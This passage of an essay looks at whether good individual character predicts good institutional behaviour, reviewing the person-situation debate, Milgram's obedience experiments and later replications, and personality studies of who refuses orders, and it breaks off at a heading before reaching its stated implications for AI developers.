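# Does good individual character predict good institutional behaviour? Evidence from obedience experiments, assigned roles and workplace misconduct, and what it implies for AI developers

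## What is being predicted, and how prediction is measured

People often infer how an institution will behave from the character of its members. They trust a bank because its clerks are honest, or an artificial intelligence (AI) company because its founders and engineers seem to mean well. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, such as honesty or agreeableness, and a person's character consists of their morally relevant dispositions. Institutional behaviour is what an organisation does as a body, as distinct from what each member does or wants. How well members' character predicts institutional behaviour depends on what people do once they hold a role (a position with expected duties and conduct, such as guard, nurse, manager or engineer) and on how the organisation combines many people's conduct into one act.

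Someone who expects a hospital to behave well because good people work there could mean one of three things. The first is that a nurse's honesty predicts how that nurse will act on the ward. A researcher can test this by measuring many nurses' honesty and comparing each nurse's score with their conduct. The second is that the staff's honesty predicts what the hospital does. Testing this requires many hospitals, because a thousand nurses in one hospital supply a single data point. The third is that the director's character predicts how the hospital behaves. Testing this requires many directors and many hospitals, preferably including some hospitals that changed director, to see whether their conduct changed too.

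Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, the more honest agents within every sales office might cheat customers less than their colleagues do, while offices with more honest staff might cheat customers more than other offices because they happen to set harsher targets. Researchers have long treated individuals and groups separately. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927), a set of articles on schoolchildren's moral knowledge, has one article on standards and behaviour in individuals and another on group standards and group conduct.

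Selection, meaning which kinds of people join an organisation, stay in it or leave it, can distort the answer at every level. A trade that attracts ruthless people will look as if it makes people ruthless. But if a firm hires only very honest people, its employees will differ so little in honesty that honesty will correlate with almost nothing inside the firm, even if it is the reason the firm behaves well.

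### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence is in the form of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. When r is 0, a straight-line rule based on one measure doesn't help predict the other, and when r is 1, it predicts the other exactly.

A table of people makes the values in between easier to picture. Suppose 200 employees take a test of honesty, 100 score above the median and 100 below it, and half of the 200 later behave well by some standard while half behave badly. If r is .30, 65 of the 100 high scorers behave well, compared with 35 of the 100 low scorers. These percentages are 50% plus or minus half the correlation. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, recommend this way of showing a correlation, which Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced in 1982. The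 figures are exact if both measures have only two values. If the .30 comes from graded scores that the researcher later splits at the median, the gap is smaller, about 60% against 40%, as Funder and Ozer also note. In both cases the test is a real help in predicting behaviour, but more than a third of the high scorers still behave badly.

Serious misconduct is usually much rarer than one person in two, which changes the table. Suppose the base rate of fraud (the share of the whole group who commit it) is 10%, or 20 of the 200 employees. With an r of .30, 19 of those 20 are low scorers and one is a high scorer. But 81 of the 100 low scorers never commit fraud, so an employer who rejected all the low scorers would mostly be rejecting innocent people.

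Researchers often square a correlation, r, to get the share of variance explained, which turns .30 into just 9%. Funder and Ozer think this is misleading, and they borrow a coin game to show why. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps any coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates .45 with the payoff and the dime's .89, a ratio of two to one that matches the coins' values. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime appear to matter four times as much. The squared figures are correct as shares of variance, but r is a better guide to how much a trait matters to what people do.

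### The person-situation debate

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did the early work on whether honesty is one trait or many habits. In studies published between 1928 and 1930, they gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. A child who cheated on one kind of test often behaved honestly on another, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was largely specific to the situation. Time magazine reported on tests that May ran with 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. Supervision plainly made a difference in these tests, but 3% of the pupils cheated even while teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes.

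Theodore Newcomb, another American psychologist, kept daily records of behaviour such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table or played alone. He checked whether the same boys stood out in different situations. *Integrative Science of the Person*, a much later review by Walter Mischel, reports that the average correlation was about .14, and that this shocked Newcomb so much that he eventually became a social psychologist.

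By then Mischel had turned such findings into a general challenge. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* he coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between a questionnaire score and conduct measured in some other way. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the passage and adds that Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to .40. Mischel accepted, however, that one questionnaire often predicts another much better than that. Mischel (2009) thought colleagues took the book badly because he had asked whether the field's assumptions were wrong, when others blamed poor methods.

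The dispute that followed is known as the person-situation debate. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes it as a debate over whether the person or the situation matters more for what people do. Situationism is the view that features of the setting explain conduct better than character does. Many readers thought Mischel held an extreme form of this view, and in 1973 he complained that they had misread him as saying that people show no consistencies at all.

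Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that psychologists expected too much of single acts. What a person does on one occasion reflects mood and chance as well as any trait, and averaging over many occasions cancels out these other influences. Funder and Ozer report his finding that a person's average behaviour over 14 days predicted the same person's average over the next 14 days at r = .80 to .90. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how averaging raises the correlation. If any two single days correlate at r, the averages of two sets of k days correlate at kr / (1 + (k - 1)r). With k = 14, an r of .30 gives .86 and an r of .20 gives .78. So the same people can show a low correlation between single acts and a high one between averages.

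But Epstein's result is weaker evidence about how people will behave in a new role than it seems. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) distinguishes stability, the match between two periods of time, from consistency, the match between two situations. Epstein compared consecutive fortnights in the same people's lives, and most people have the same desk and colleagues from one fortnight to the next. Some of the .80 to .90 may therefore come from repeated situations. A student who becomes a prison guard leaves those situations behind, and no amount of observation from student life can fully make up for the change.

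Averaging also helps only when there are many actions to average. Robert Abelson calculated in 1985 that a baseball player's batting skill has a correlation of only .056 with the outcome of a single turn at bat, but over the 550 or so turns in a season, skill separates strong teams from weak ones. Similarly, a slight difference in honesty could show clearly in a salesperson's conduct over a year and be nearly useless for predicting a single decision. Organisations do harm both through conduct repeated over time and through single decisions, and character should be a better guide to the former.

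David Funder and Daniel Ozer had replied differently in 1983, by converting the results of three famous lines of research on the power of the situation into correlations. These included Milgram's obedience experiments and studies of whether bystanders help a stranger. The effects of the setting were between .36 and .42, close to the supposed ceiling for personality. Their 2019 paper cites broader surveys in which the average published effect was .21 in both social psychology and personality psychology. Both averages are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish large effects.

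This was a fair answer to critics who called a correlation of .30 trivial. It does not show that settings and traits influence conduct equally, because a correlation measures differences in conduct, not its overall level. The figure for Milgram, for instance, describes how obedience changed as he varied the distance of the experimenter and the victim. It leaves out the effect of whatever all his versions had in common. If a role led everyone who held it to do the same harmful thing, no trait could correlate with that conduct, and comparing people within the role would not reveal the role's effect.

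Funder thinks the debate between persons and situations is over and was mistaken from the start, since the influence of one need not come at the other's expense. Most researchers now accept some form of interactionism, the view that conduct depends on how disposition and setting combine. Mischel came to accept it too. He and his colleagues watched children at a summer camp and described each child by "if-then" patterns. For example, one child would become verbally aggressive if another child teased him, while a second child would not. These patterns are harder to use for prediction than a single honesty score. Funder cites a study in which people's general tendencies had a stability of around .80, compared with about .30 for their individual if-then patterns.

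### The philosophers' argument against character

Gilbert Harman, in papers from 1999 onwards, and John Doris, above all in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, brought this evidence into ethics. They used it to criticise Aristotelian virtue ethics, which puts lasting traits such as courage and compassion at the centre of moral life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs the argument as one about what Doris calls global traits. A person with a global trait shows it repeatedly in similar conditions and also across very different ones, including those that make it hard. If most people had compassion in this sense, well-designed experiments would find most people acting compassionately across such conditions. The experiments do not find this, so most people lack the trait. Doris allows that people may have local traits, such as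 honesty in the courtroom, but a person with that trait may not be honest in a bar.

Harman and Doris relied on experiments in which something trivial made a large difference to whether people helped. In one from 1972, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a payphone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, against 4% of those who had found nothing. Later researchers had trouble replicating that result, so it should not carry much weight. John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 study found a less extreme difference, with 63% of passers-by who had time to spare helping a man who seemed to be in distress, against 10% of those in a hurry. Sceptics such as Harman and Doris deny that apparently good character gives much assurance of good conduct. Neither concludes that traits do not exist, though critics often attribute that view to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*,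 which Doris co-wrote, says that both sides accept lasting differences between people.

Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue is rare. Aristotle thought that most people obey from fear of penalties, so experiments in which most people behave poorly don't refute a theory like his, however many there are. Rachana Kamtekar adds that a virtue includes practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation requires, and that conduct which looks erratic from outside may make sense to the person acting. For example, someone hurrying to keep a promise at least has a reason for not stopping to help. But failing to find a dime is not a reason for not helping, and some of Darley and Batson's hurried passers-by never noticed the victim, so they can hardly have weighed him against their appointment.

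The reply that virtue is rare may well save the ethical theory, but it concedes nearly all of the case for trusting institutions because their staff are good. An organisation that needs hundreds of employees cannot draw them all from a rare few. Character could still predict who behaves better, however, because a setting can greatly change everybody's conduct while leaving their ranking much the same. The experiments measured how many people helped, while a correlation between character and helping depends on which people did. Hurry cut the share who helped from 63% to 10%, but the 10% who stopped anyway may have been the most compassionate people in the study.

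### Ten people and one decision

Knowing each member perfectly would not be enough to predict what an organisation does, because the outcome also depends on its decision rule. Suppose a committee of ten considers a harmful proposal, and each member independently refuses with probability 20%. If one refusal blocks the proposal, it goes ahead only when all ten comply, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. If blocking it takes six refusals, the same committee lets it through over 99% of the time, because six or more members refuse in only about 0.6% of cases.

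Better people would help under both rules, though very unequally. If each member's chance of refusing rose from 20% to 40%, the act would go ahead 0.6% of the time where one refusal is enough to stop it, but still about 83% of the time where six are needed.

The example assumes that committee members act independently, but members of real committees watch each other. In an experiment that Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin published in 1969, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% went to help, compared with 7% of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. According to *The Effects of the Situation*, a textbook chapter, Darley and Latané proposed that onlookers hold back because they share the responsibility for acting and the blame for not acting, and because a person who cannot see the others may assume that one of them has already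 acted.

Street recordings are more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 219 videos of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 people were present and just under four of them, roughly 23%, intervened. That is close to the individual rate in the committee example, and here too the measure required only one person to act. If 16 people each had an independent 23% chance of intervening, at least one would do so about 98% of the time. The observed rate would be lower if some people hold back together, but differences in danger and crowd size between incidents would also lower it on their own.

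In the extreme case, nine members of the committee copy whoever speaks first. The act then goes ahead 80% of the time under either rule, because the first speaker decides the outcome. If the chair always speaks first, only the chair's character predicts what the committee does.

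## Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, gave ordinary people a role that required them to hurt a stranger and counted how many complied. He ran the experiments between August 1961 and May 1962, and they became the best-known evidence for situationism. One result made them famous, but Milgram tried 23 versions of the procedure, and the share of participants who obeyed ranged from almost none to almost all.

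### The procedure and the first result

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Milgram used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and they thought they had volunteered for a study of memory and learning. Each man received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened next.

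Two men working for Milgram met the volunteer at the laboratory. One was a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat, and the other was a mild-mannered accountant of 47 who posed as a second volunteer. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips from a hat, supposedly to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the volunteer always got that role. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in an adjoining room, fixed an electrode to his wrist and told him that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage.

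The teacher sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received a real 45-volt shock as a sample. Then he read out pairs of words, tested whether the learner remembered them, and gave a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner, who never received shocks, gave about three wrong answers for every right one. In this first version, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then stopped responding, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. In most later versions, the learner protested out loud. Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be released at 150 and gave an agonised scream at 285.

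Whenever a teacher hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four set phrases, or prods. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Milgram counted people as obedient only if they went to 450 volts. The experimenter had no power to punish anyone for refusing.

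Milgram asked 14 final-year psychology students at Yale to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average they predicted that 1.2 would go to the maximum of 450 volts, and the most pessimistic student predicted three. Psychiatrists predicted that a "pathological fringe" of about one person in a thousand would do so. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) report in *Shock Treatment* that when people forecast their own conduct, none expected to go beyond 300 volts. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went to 450 volts and nobody stopped before 300.

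The psychiatrists predicted conduct from character. They assumed that only a disturbed person would obey to the end, so they expected the share who did to roughly match the share of people who are disturbed. One of Milgram's colleagues reasoned similarly when about 60% of Yale undergraduates obeyed in early trials. He attributed the result to the choice of subjects, saying that Yale students were unusually aggressive and competitive and that ordinary people would behave quite differently. When Milgram tested ordinary people from New Haven, they behaved much as the students had.

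The obedient men seem to have had the usual aversion to hurting people. Many of the 40 participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin, 14 laughed or smiled nervously, and some called the experiment senseless but continued. Their aversion affected how they felt more than whether they stopped.

### How far obedience moved with the setting

In one version, the experimenter let the teacher choose the shock on each of 30 trials. The average choice was below 60 volts, which was too low to make the learner grunt. Of the 40 teachers, 38 never went past the learner's first loud protest at 150 volts, and only one went to 450. Someone who had watched only these sessions could have vouched for the volunteers in good faith, but would have been badly wrong about what most people from the same pool did under orders.

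Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of the 23 versions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. (Nick Haslam, who led this work, is not the Alexander Haslam of *Shock Treatment*.) Of the 740 people in the 21 versions, 323 obeyed to the end, or 43.6%, well below the famous 65%. The table gives their counts for ten versions.

| Version | Obeyed to 450 volts |
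|---|---|
| Teacher reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a telephone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
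| Two experimenters contradict each other | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The researchers described each version by 14 features and used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of obeying (the number who obey divided by the number who refuse) while the others stay the same. Eight features mattered, and explicit instructions had the largest effect. When nobody told the teacher to raise the voltage, the odds of going to the end were about a sixteenth as high. When two fellow teachers refused, the odds were about a twelfth as high. Obedience also fell when the experimenter was away, when two experimenters disagreed, when the learner was physically closer, and when he was a friend or relative. It rose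 when the teacher only assisted and someone else pressed the switch.

The authority's legitimacy also mattered, but unexpectedly, people obeyed more when a supposed fellow volunteer took charge than when a scientist did, other things equal. Nick Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result comes from overlap between the features, and only 40 people took part in the two versions involved. The prestige of the place made no clear difference once they allowed for everything else, although textbooks often cite the Bridgeport result as proof that it does.

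Each rate is uncertain because the groups were small. Two versions that differed only in the actors who played the experimenter and the learner had obedience rates of 65% and 50%. Four of the eight features, including the refusal of fellow teachers, appeared in only one version each, so the analysis cannot separate their effects from those of anything else unique to that version. But the gap between 37 out of 40 and 4 out of 40 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

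The counts also allow a rough estimate of how much the setting explained. If participants who went to 450 volts score 1 and the rest score 0, differences between the 21 versions account for about 23% of the variance in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of .48. The other 77% is variation among people who faced the same version. It includes any effect of character, but also mood, doubts about the shocks, differences in the experimenter's conduct and chance. The 23% also depends on which versions Milgram chose to run.

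The version in which 37 of 40 people continued most resembles work in a large organisation, where one employee prepares what another carries out. These teachers said afterwards that the man who pressed the switch was responsible. Only three people refused, so even a perfect measure of character could have picked out no more than those three.

Milgram designed his settings to produce obedience. In *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, Russell (2024) uses Milgram's archive to show that Milgram adjusted the procedure in pilot studies to get a high obedience rate in the first official experiment. When teachers could neither see nor hear the learner, virtually all of them went to the end, so Milgram added the pounding on the wall to lower the rate a little. The payment, the small steps between switches and the wall between the two men all made it easier to continue. The 65% is therefore the result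 of a procedure Milgram adjusted over several attempts, not a natural rate of human obedience. Milgram also left the version with friends and relatives out of his 1974 book, so its readers missed some of the best evidence that a personal tie protects the victim. Russell thinks he probably left it out because he feared ethical criticism.

In Russell's account, officials at the institutions behind the research noticed the danger to volunteers but dealt mainly with who would be liable for it. In July 1961 the director of the National Science Foundation, which had agreed to fund the experiments, had doubts about the volunteers' safety. The foundation wanted to know whether it or Yale would be liable for any harm, and its lawyer thought Yale would. The funding went ahead, and the volunteers signed a form that released Yale from legal claims.

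### Why people continued

Milgram explained obedience by the agentic state, in which a person feels like the instrument of an authority and not responsible for the act. The session of a man of about fifty, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, fits this explanation well. Prozi protested that he was not going to kill the man in the next room and asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to him. The experimenter said that he would. Prozi carried on, asked again after 375 volts, got the same answer and went to 450. If Milgram's explanation is right, a person's moral standards can be good and still not affect what they do as a subordinate, because they apply those standards only to acts they regard as their own.

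The evidence on responsibility is less clear-cut than Prozi's case. Milgram later asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves, according to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), a study from SWPS University in Wrocław, Poland. The Polish researchers still favour the agentic state as an explanation. They point out that people who have just hurt someone may blame themselves in a way they did not at the time. This is reasonable, but it also means that the best available measurement cannot support the theory.

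The fourth prod is a bigger problem, because someone who feels like an instrument should respond well to a plain order, yet people who were told they had no choice nearly always refused. They had already resisted three prods, so perhaps nothing would have moved them, but the order also worked worst in a separate experiment that gave different people different prods. The Polish researchers object that the task in that experiment harmed nobody. They also argue that the fourth prod failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave at any time. Milgram's 1963 paper describes a weaker promise, that participants could keep the money whatever happened.

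Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who also ran the BBC prison study, explain the order's failure with the theory of engaged followership, which holds that people carry out harmful instructions because they identify with the leader's cause. The experimenter treats the teacher as a partner in science when he makes a request, but becomes an opponent when he gives an order. On this view, good intentions add to the danger, because a person who cares about advancing knowledge has more reason to continue.

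To test this, Haslam, Reicher and Millard restaged five versions with 14 professional actors. Each actor developed a character with a film director, who did not tell them what the experiment involved. All 14 went to at least 195 volts, and of the ten who heard the fourth prod, nine stopped at once. The actors then rated how much their characters had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. The difference between the two ratings correlated .56 with the highest shock given. Identification with the learner alone correlated -.59 with the highest shock, while identification with the experimenter correlated only .36, which could easily be chance among 14 people. So the study is better evidence that sympathy for a victim restrains people than that devotion to science drives them. But the actors gave these ratings after the session, when one who had just walked out would naturally report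 more sympathy with the learner.

Reicher and colleagues had earlier asked psychologists and students to read about the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how strongly a participant in each would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where they expected more identification with the experimenter. The Polish researchers reply that in one of the standard versions, the psychologists expected participants to identify more with the learner, yet most participants went to the end. Both findings can be true, because a correlation across versions doesn't explain the overall level of obedience.

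In 2024, Nestar Russell and Künstler proposed a more ordinary explanation, that people obeyed because they feared an open confrontation. Milgram had noticed this fear himself, and wrote that people dreaded appearing arrogant or rude if they broke off. Künstler compared the versions in which stopping required a clash with the experimenter with those in which it did not. *Becoming a teacher* reports that obedience averaged 54.61% in the first group and 11.25% in the second. Yet obedience also fell from 62.5% to 30% as Milgram brought the learner closer, although the experimenter stayed in the room and refusing him was no easier. Reluctance to offend must therefore compete with concern for the victim. To the extent that this reluctance matters, consideration for other people can encourage obedience as well as refusal, because the teacher also wants to spare the experimenter's feelings.

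All of these accounts depend on the teachers having thought they might really be hurting someone. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that many must have guessed that Yale would not let a volunteer come to harm. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, found support for this in an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, in which most of the obedient people justified going on by saying they did not think the learner was really suffering. This suggests that people were more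 likely to stop if they were sure of the harm, which reflects better on their character.

Doubt that the shocks were real probably explains some of the obedience but not most of it. Milgram reported that 80.1% of participants later said they had fully or probably believed in the shocks, and the men in the first experiment rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.42 on average on a 14-point scale. Someone who has just gone to 450 volts also has a strong reason to decide afterwards that the shocks were fake, so obedience may have caused some of the reported disbelief.

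Russell, drawing on work with Gregory, adds that no teacher could be certain whether the shocks were real. A teacher who suspected a trick and carried on was risking another man's safety. One participant whose friend was the learner said he did not believe in the shocks but refused anyway, because he could not take that chance. The argument is more useful for assigning blame than for predicting behaviour. A person who thinks there is a small chance of harm faces a much easier decision than one who is sure of it, and many employees who take part in wrongdoing think the chance of harm is small.

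### Later experiments and the Yale tapes

Ethics committees would no longer allow Milgram's full procedure. In 2009 Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, avoided this problem by ending the session at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to be let out and where Milgram's participants were most likely to refuse. In Burger's basic version, 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's. Obedience did not differ significantly between men and women, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter.

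Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse first, but this had no apparent effect. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2017), he found this surprising because these participants had also seen that refusing brought no bad consequences. Milgram's defiant teachers had reduced obedience to 10%, but he used two of them, and his sessions lasted long enough for their example to take effect later. Until someone tests these differences directly, it would be unwise to assume that a single objector will lead others to refuse.

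The researchers in Wrocław used Burger's shortened procedure, with ten switches, and told participants at least three times that they could withdraw and keep their pay. They also removed the learner's final cry to be let out. Of the 40 people who only tested the learner, 90% pressed all ten switches. Another 40 first taught him the material, which the researchers expected to make them feel more responsible for him. Of these, 77.5% pressed all ten, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who had taught him needed more prodding, by a statistically significant margin. Helping the learner first seems to have made people more hesitant, without making most of them stop.

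Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, held some sessions at a university and others elsewhere, and presented some as science and others as marketing research. Neither the location nor the stated purpose made a significant difference, and obedience was close to Milgram's levels. This is a problem for engaged followership, since few people can see marketing research as a noble cause. Its defenders could answer that people identify with whatever project they have agreed to help, but then the theory is little help in predicting which employers will get obedience. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports another replication in which the sex of the person in charge did not matter either.

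For their paper "From legitimate to illegitimate violence" in *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy re-examined the original recordings of 136 sessions from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one. Petrova (2026) describes their findings in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*. For every shock, the teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Obedient participants skipped or spoiled at least one of these steps in 48.4% of shock sequences, and none followed the whole procedure throughout. Participants who eventually quit broke the procedure in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. The most common violation in obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, which made it impossible for him to hear it.

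Someone who continued out of devotion to the memory study would presumably have tried to keep it valid, so the violations also count against engaged followership. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter contributed by letting the errors pass, and that the sessions became coercive as the scientific purpose fell away. Kaposi draws the broader moral in his essay *‘Please continue’* that "it is not enough to mean well." Part of the gap between 48.4% and 30.6% may come from timing. Violations were rare in the quiet early stage and common once the protests grew, and people who quit had spent less time in the later stages. The recordings also cannot show whether people broke the rules out of panic, forgetfulness or a wish to get the session over with.

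### From one hour to a career

The differences between Milgram's versions are strong evidence that the setting affected obedience, because he drew on the same pool of volunteers throughout. He ran the versions one after another and did not assign people to them at random, so in principle the volunteers could have changed over time. But he ran the version that 92.5% of people completed immediately before the one that 2.5% completed, and no plausible change in the volunteers' character could account for a difference that large.

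The experiments are much weaker evidence that character is unimportant. Milgram saw each person in the role only once, for about an hour, so Epstein's warning about single acts applies. In the first experiment, 14 of the 40 men refused under the same pressure that the other 26 gave in to. Whether a personality test could have identified the 14 beforehand is a separate question, and other researchers have since collected data on it.

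Milgram's volunteers also had little time to think and could not talk the decision over with anyone, as Milgram himself noted. An engineer who receives a troubling instruction can take days to think about it, ask a colleague, consult a lawyer and resign. But the engineer also has a salary, a mortgage, friends at work and perhaps years of loyalty to the firm, while Milgram's experimenter could neither threaten people nor reward them. Some of these differences should make refusal more common in a career than in the laboratory and others should make it rarer, so Milgram's obedience rates set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often employees will obey.

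Chance appeared to decide who became the teacher in Milgram's experiments, whereas people apply for jobs, employers choose among them, and those who object can leave. A refusal in Milgram's laboratory also ended the shocks, but an employer can give the same task to somebody else. If 65% of people would obey, a manager who asks three of them separately will find at least one willing person about 96% of the time. If each of the three has first watched two colleagues refuse, and only 10% then obey, as happened when Milgram tested this, all three will refuse about 73% of the time.

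## Who refuses an order: a game show, a reporting experiment and hospital nurses

Alan Elms, Milgram's research assistant, was the first to look for personality differences between people who obeyed the experimenter and those who refused. In the summer of 1961 he watched about 100 sessions through a two-way mirror, and he and Milgram competed to predict which volunteers would obey to the end. Elms recalls in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that they learned to recognise some signs, but their predictions never became fully accurate.

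Some months later Elms invited 40 of the men back to Yale for two hours of interviews and tests. To sharpen any contrast, he chose 20 who had obeyed fully even when the setting made refusal easiest, and 20 who had refused even when it made obedience easiest. The two groups did not differ significantly on any standard scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorder. But the obedient men scored higher on the F-scale, a measure of authoritarian attitudes, according to *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* by Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015). Elms and Milgram published these results in 1966. In his 1974 book, Milgram wrote that he was certain there was "a complex personality basis to obedience and disobedience", but that he knew they had not found it.

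They could easily have missed one. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study of n people has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 2.8/√n. For 40 people that is .44, well above the .20 to .30 that Mischel thought typical of personality questionnaires. Choosing extreme cases improved Elms's chances, but probably not enough to rule out a modest difference.

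### A game show with electric shocks

Jean-Léon Beauvois, Didier Courbet and Dominique Oberlé moved Milgram's procedure to a French television studio and published the results in 2012. Their 76 participants were adults from the Paris area who thought they were testing the pilot of a new quiz. Each received 40 euros, with no chance to win more. As at Yale, a rigged draw put the participant in charge of the shocks. The participant was the quiz's questioner, and an actor played the unseen contestant. The actor answered 24 of the 27 questions wrong, and the shocks rose by 20 volts each time, up to 460. The host, who presented the weather on national television, had five prods for anyone who hesitated. In the last, the host said they couldn't make the contestant lose and asked what the audience would think.

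In the standard version, 81% of 32 people went to the end. In another version, a production assistant rushed on stage at 120 volts and asked for the game to stop because it was immoral. The host brushed the objection aside, and 74% of 19 people still went to the end. The difference from the standard version was not significant, and one objector also made little difference in Burger's experiment. When the host left the stage at 80 volts, only two of seven people (28%) continued to the end. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 64%, but the result agrees with the fall in obedience when Milgram's experimenter left the room.

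About eight months later, researchers telephoned the participants from the versions in which the host had stayed. They presented the call as an opinion poll and did not mention the game show. The 66 people who took part rated themselves on the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. People who rated themselves higher on agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and cooperative, tended to give stronger shocks, with a correlation of .26 between the trait and the highest shock a person gave. The correlation was .34 for conscientiousness, the tendency to be dutiful and self-disciplined, and close to zero for extraversion, openness and neuroticism. People who placed themselves further to the right in politics also tended to give stronger shocks, with a correlation of .32.

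People usually value agreeableness and conscientiousness in a coworker, and Bègue and colleagues cite research that links both traits to less aggression and more help for others. They predicted the opposite in the studio, because both traits make people responsive to what others expect of them. An agreeable person dislikes upsetting the host, and a conscientious person likes to finish what they have agreed to do. These tendencies do good when the person in charge wants something decent. An employer who selected for them could therefore get staff who treat each other well but also carry out harmful instructions more reliably.

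Agreeableness includes a readiness to comply as well as concern for others, and a short questionnaire cannot separate the two, so the result does not show that kind people give stronger shocks. Neither trait is the same as honesty or courage.

The correlations are also uncertain, with plausible ranges of .03 to .47 for agreeableness and .11 to .54 for conscientiousness. If the researchers had adjusted for testing five traits, conscientiousness would still have been statistically significant but agreeableness would not. In the three versions they drew on, 53 of 69 people had gone to the end, so the results depend on about 16 people who stopped and when they stopped. The traits were also measured afterwards, and someone who had given 460 volts might have wanted to think of themselves as considerate and dutiful. Bègue and colleagues think the experience is unlikely to have changed such stable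 traits, but people could describe themselves differently on a questionnaire even if their traits had not changed.

In the closest thing to a repeat of the French study, completed in 2014, 39 American students went through a shortened version of Milgram's procedure. None of the Big Five personality traits predicted who obeyed. Very few students refused, so the researcher also looked at how soon and how often they needed prodding. By that measure, the more conscientious students were more reluctant to continue, the opposite of the French result. The American sample is too small to overturn the French finding, which was itself based on only 66 people, too few to establish it.

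Burger's experiment suggested a different trait, desire for control. People who refused in his basic version scored higher on it than people who continued, according to *Factors affecting obedience*, a page on the teaching site Psychology Rocks. The difference disappeared among people who had first watched someone else refuse. The trait may matter only when a person has no example to follow, which would fit interactionism, but with small groups, a result is often significant in one version and not in another by chance.

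Burger also excluded volunteers who had heard of Milgram's experiments and those who seemed likely to find the session distressing. Elms thinks both groups would have been more likely to refuse, so these exclusions may have raised the obedience rate. An employer who turns away applicants because they seem too squeamish for the work could unintentionally raise obedience in the same way.

### Recruiting friends for a harmful study

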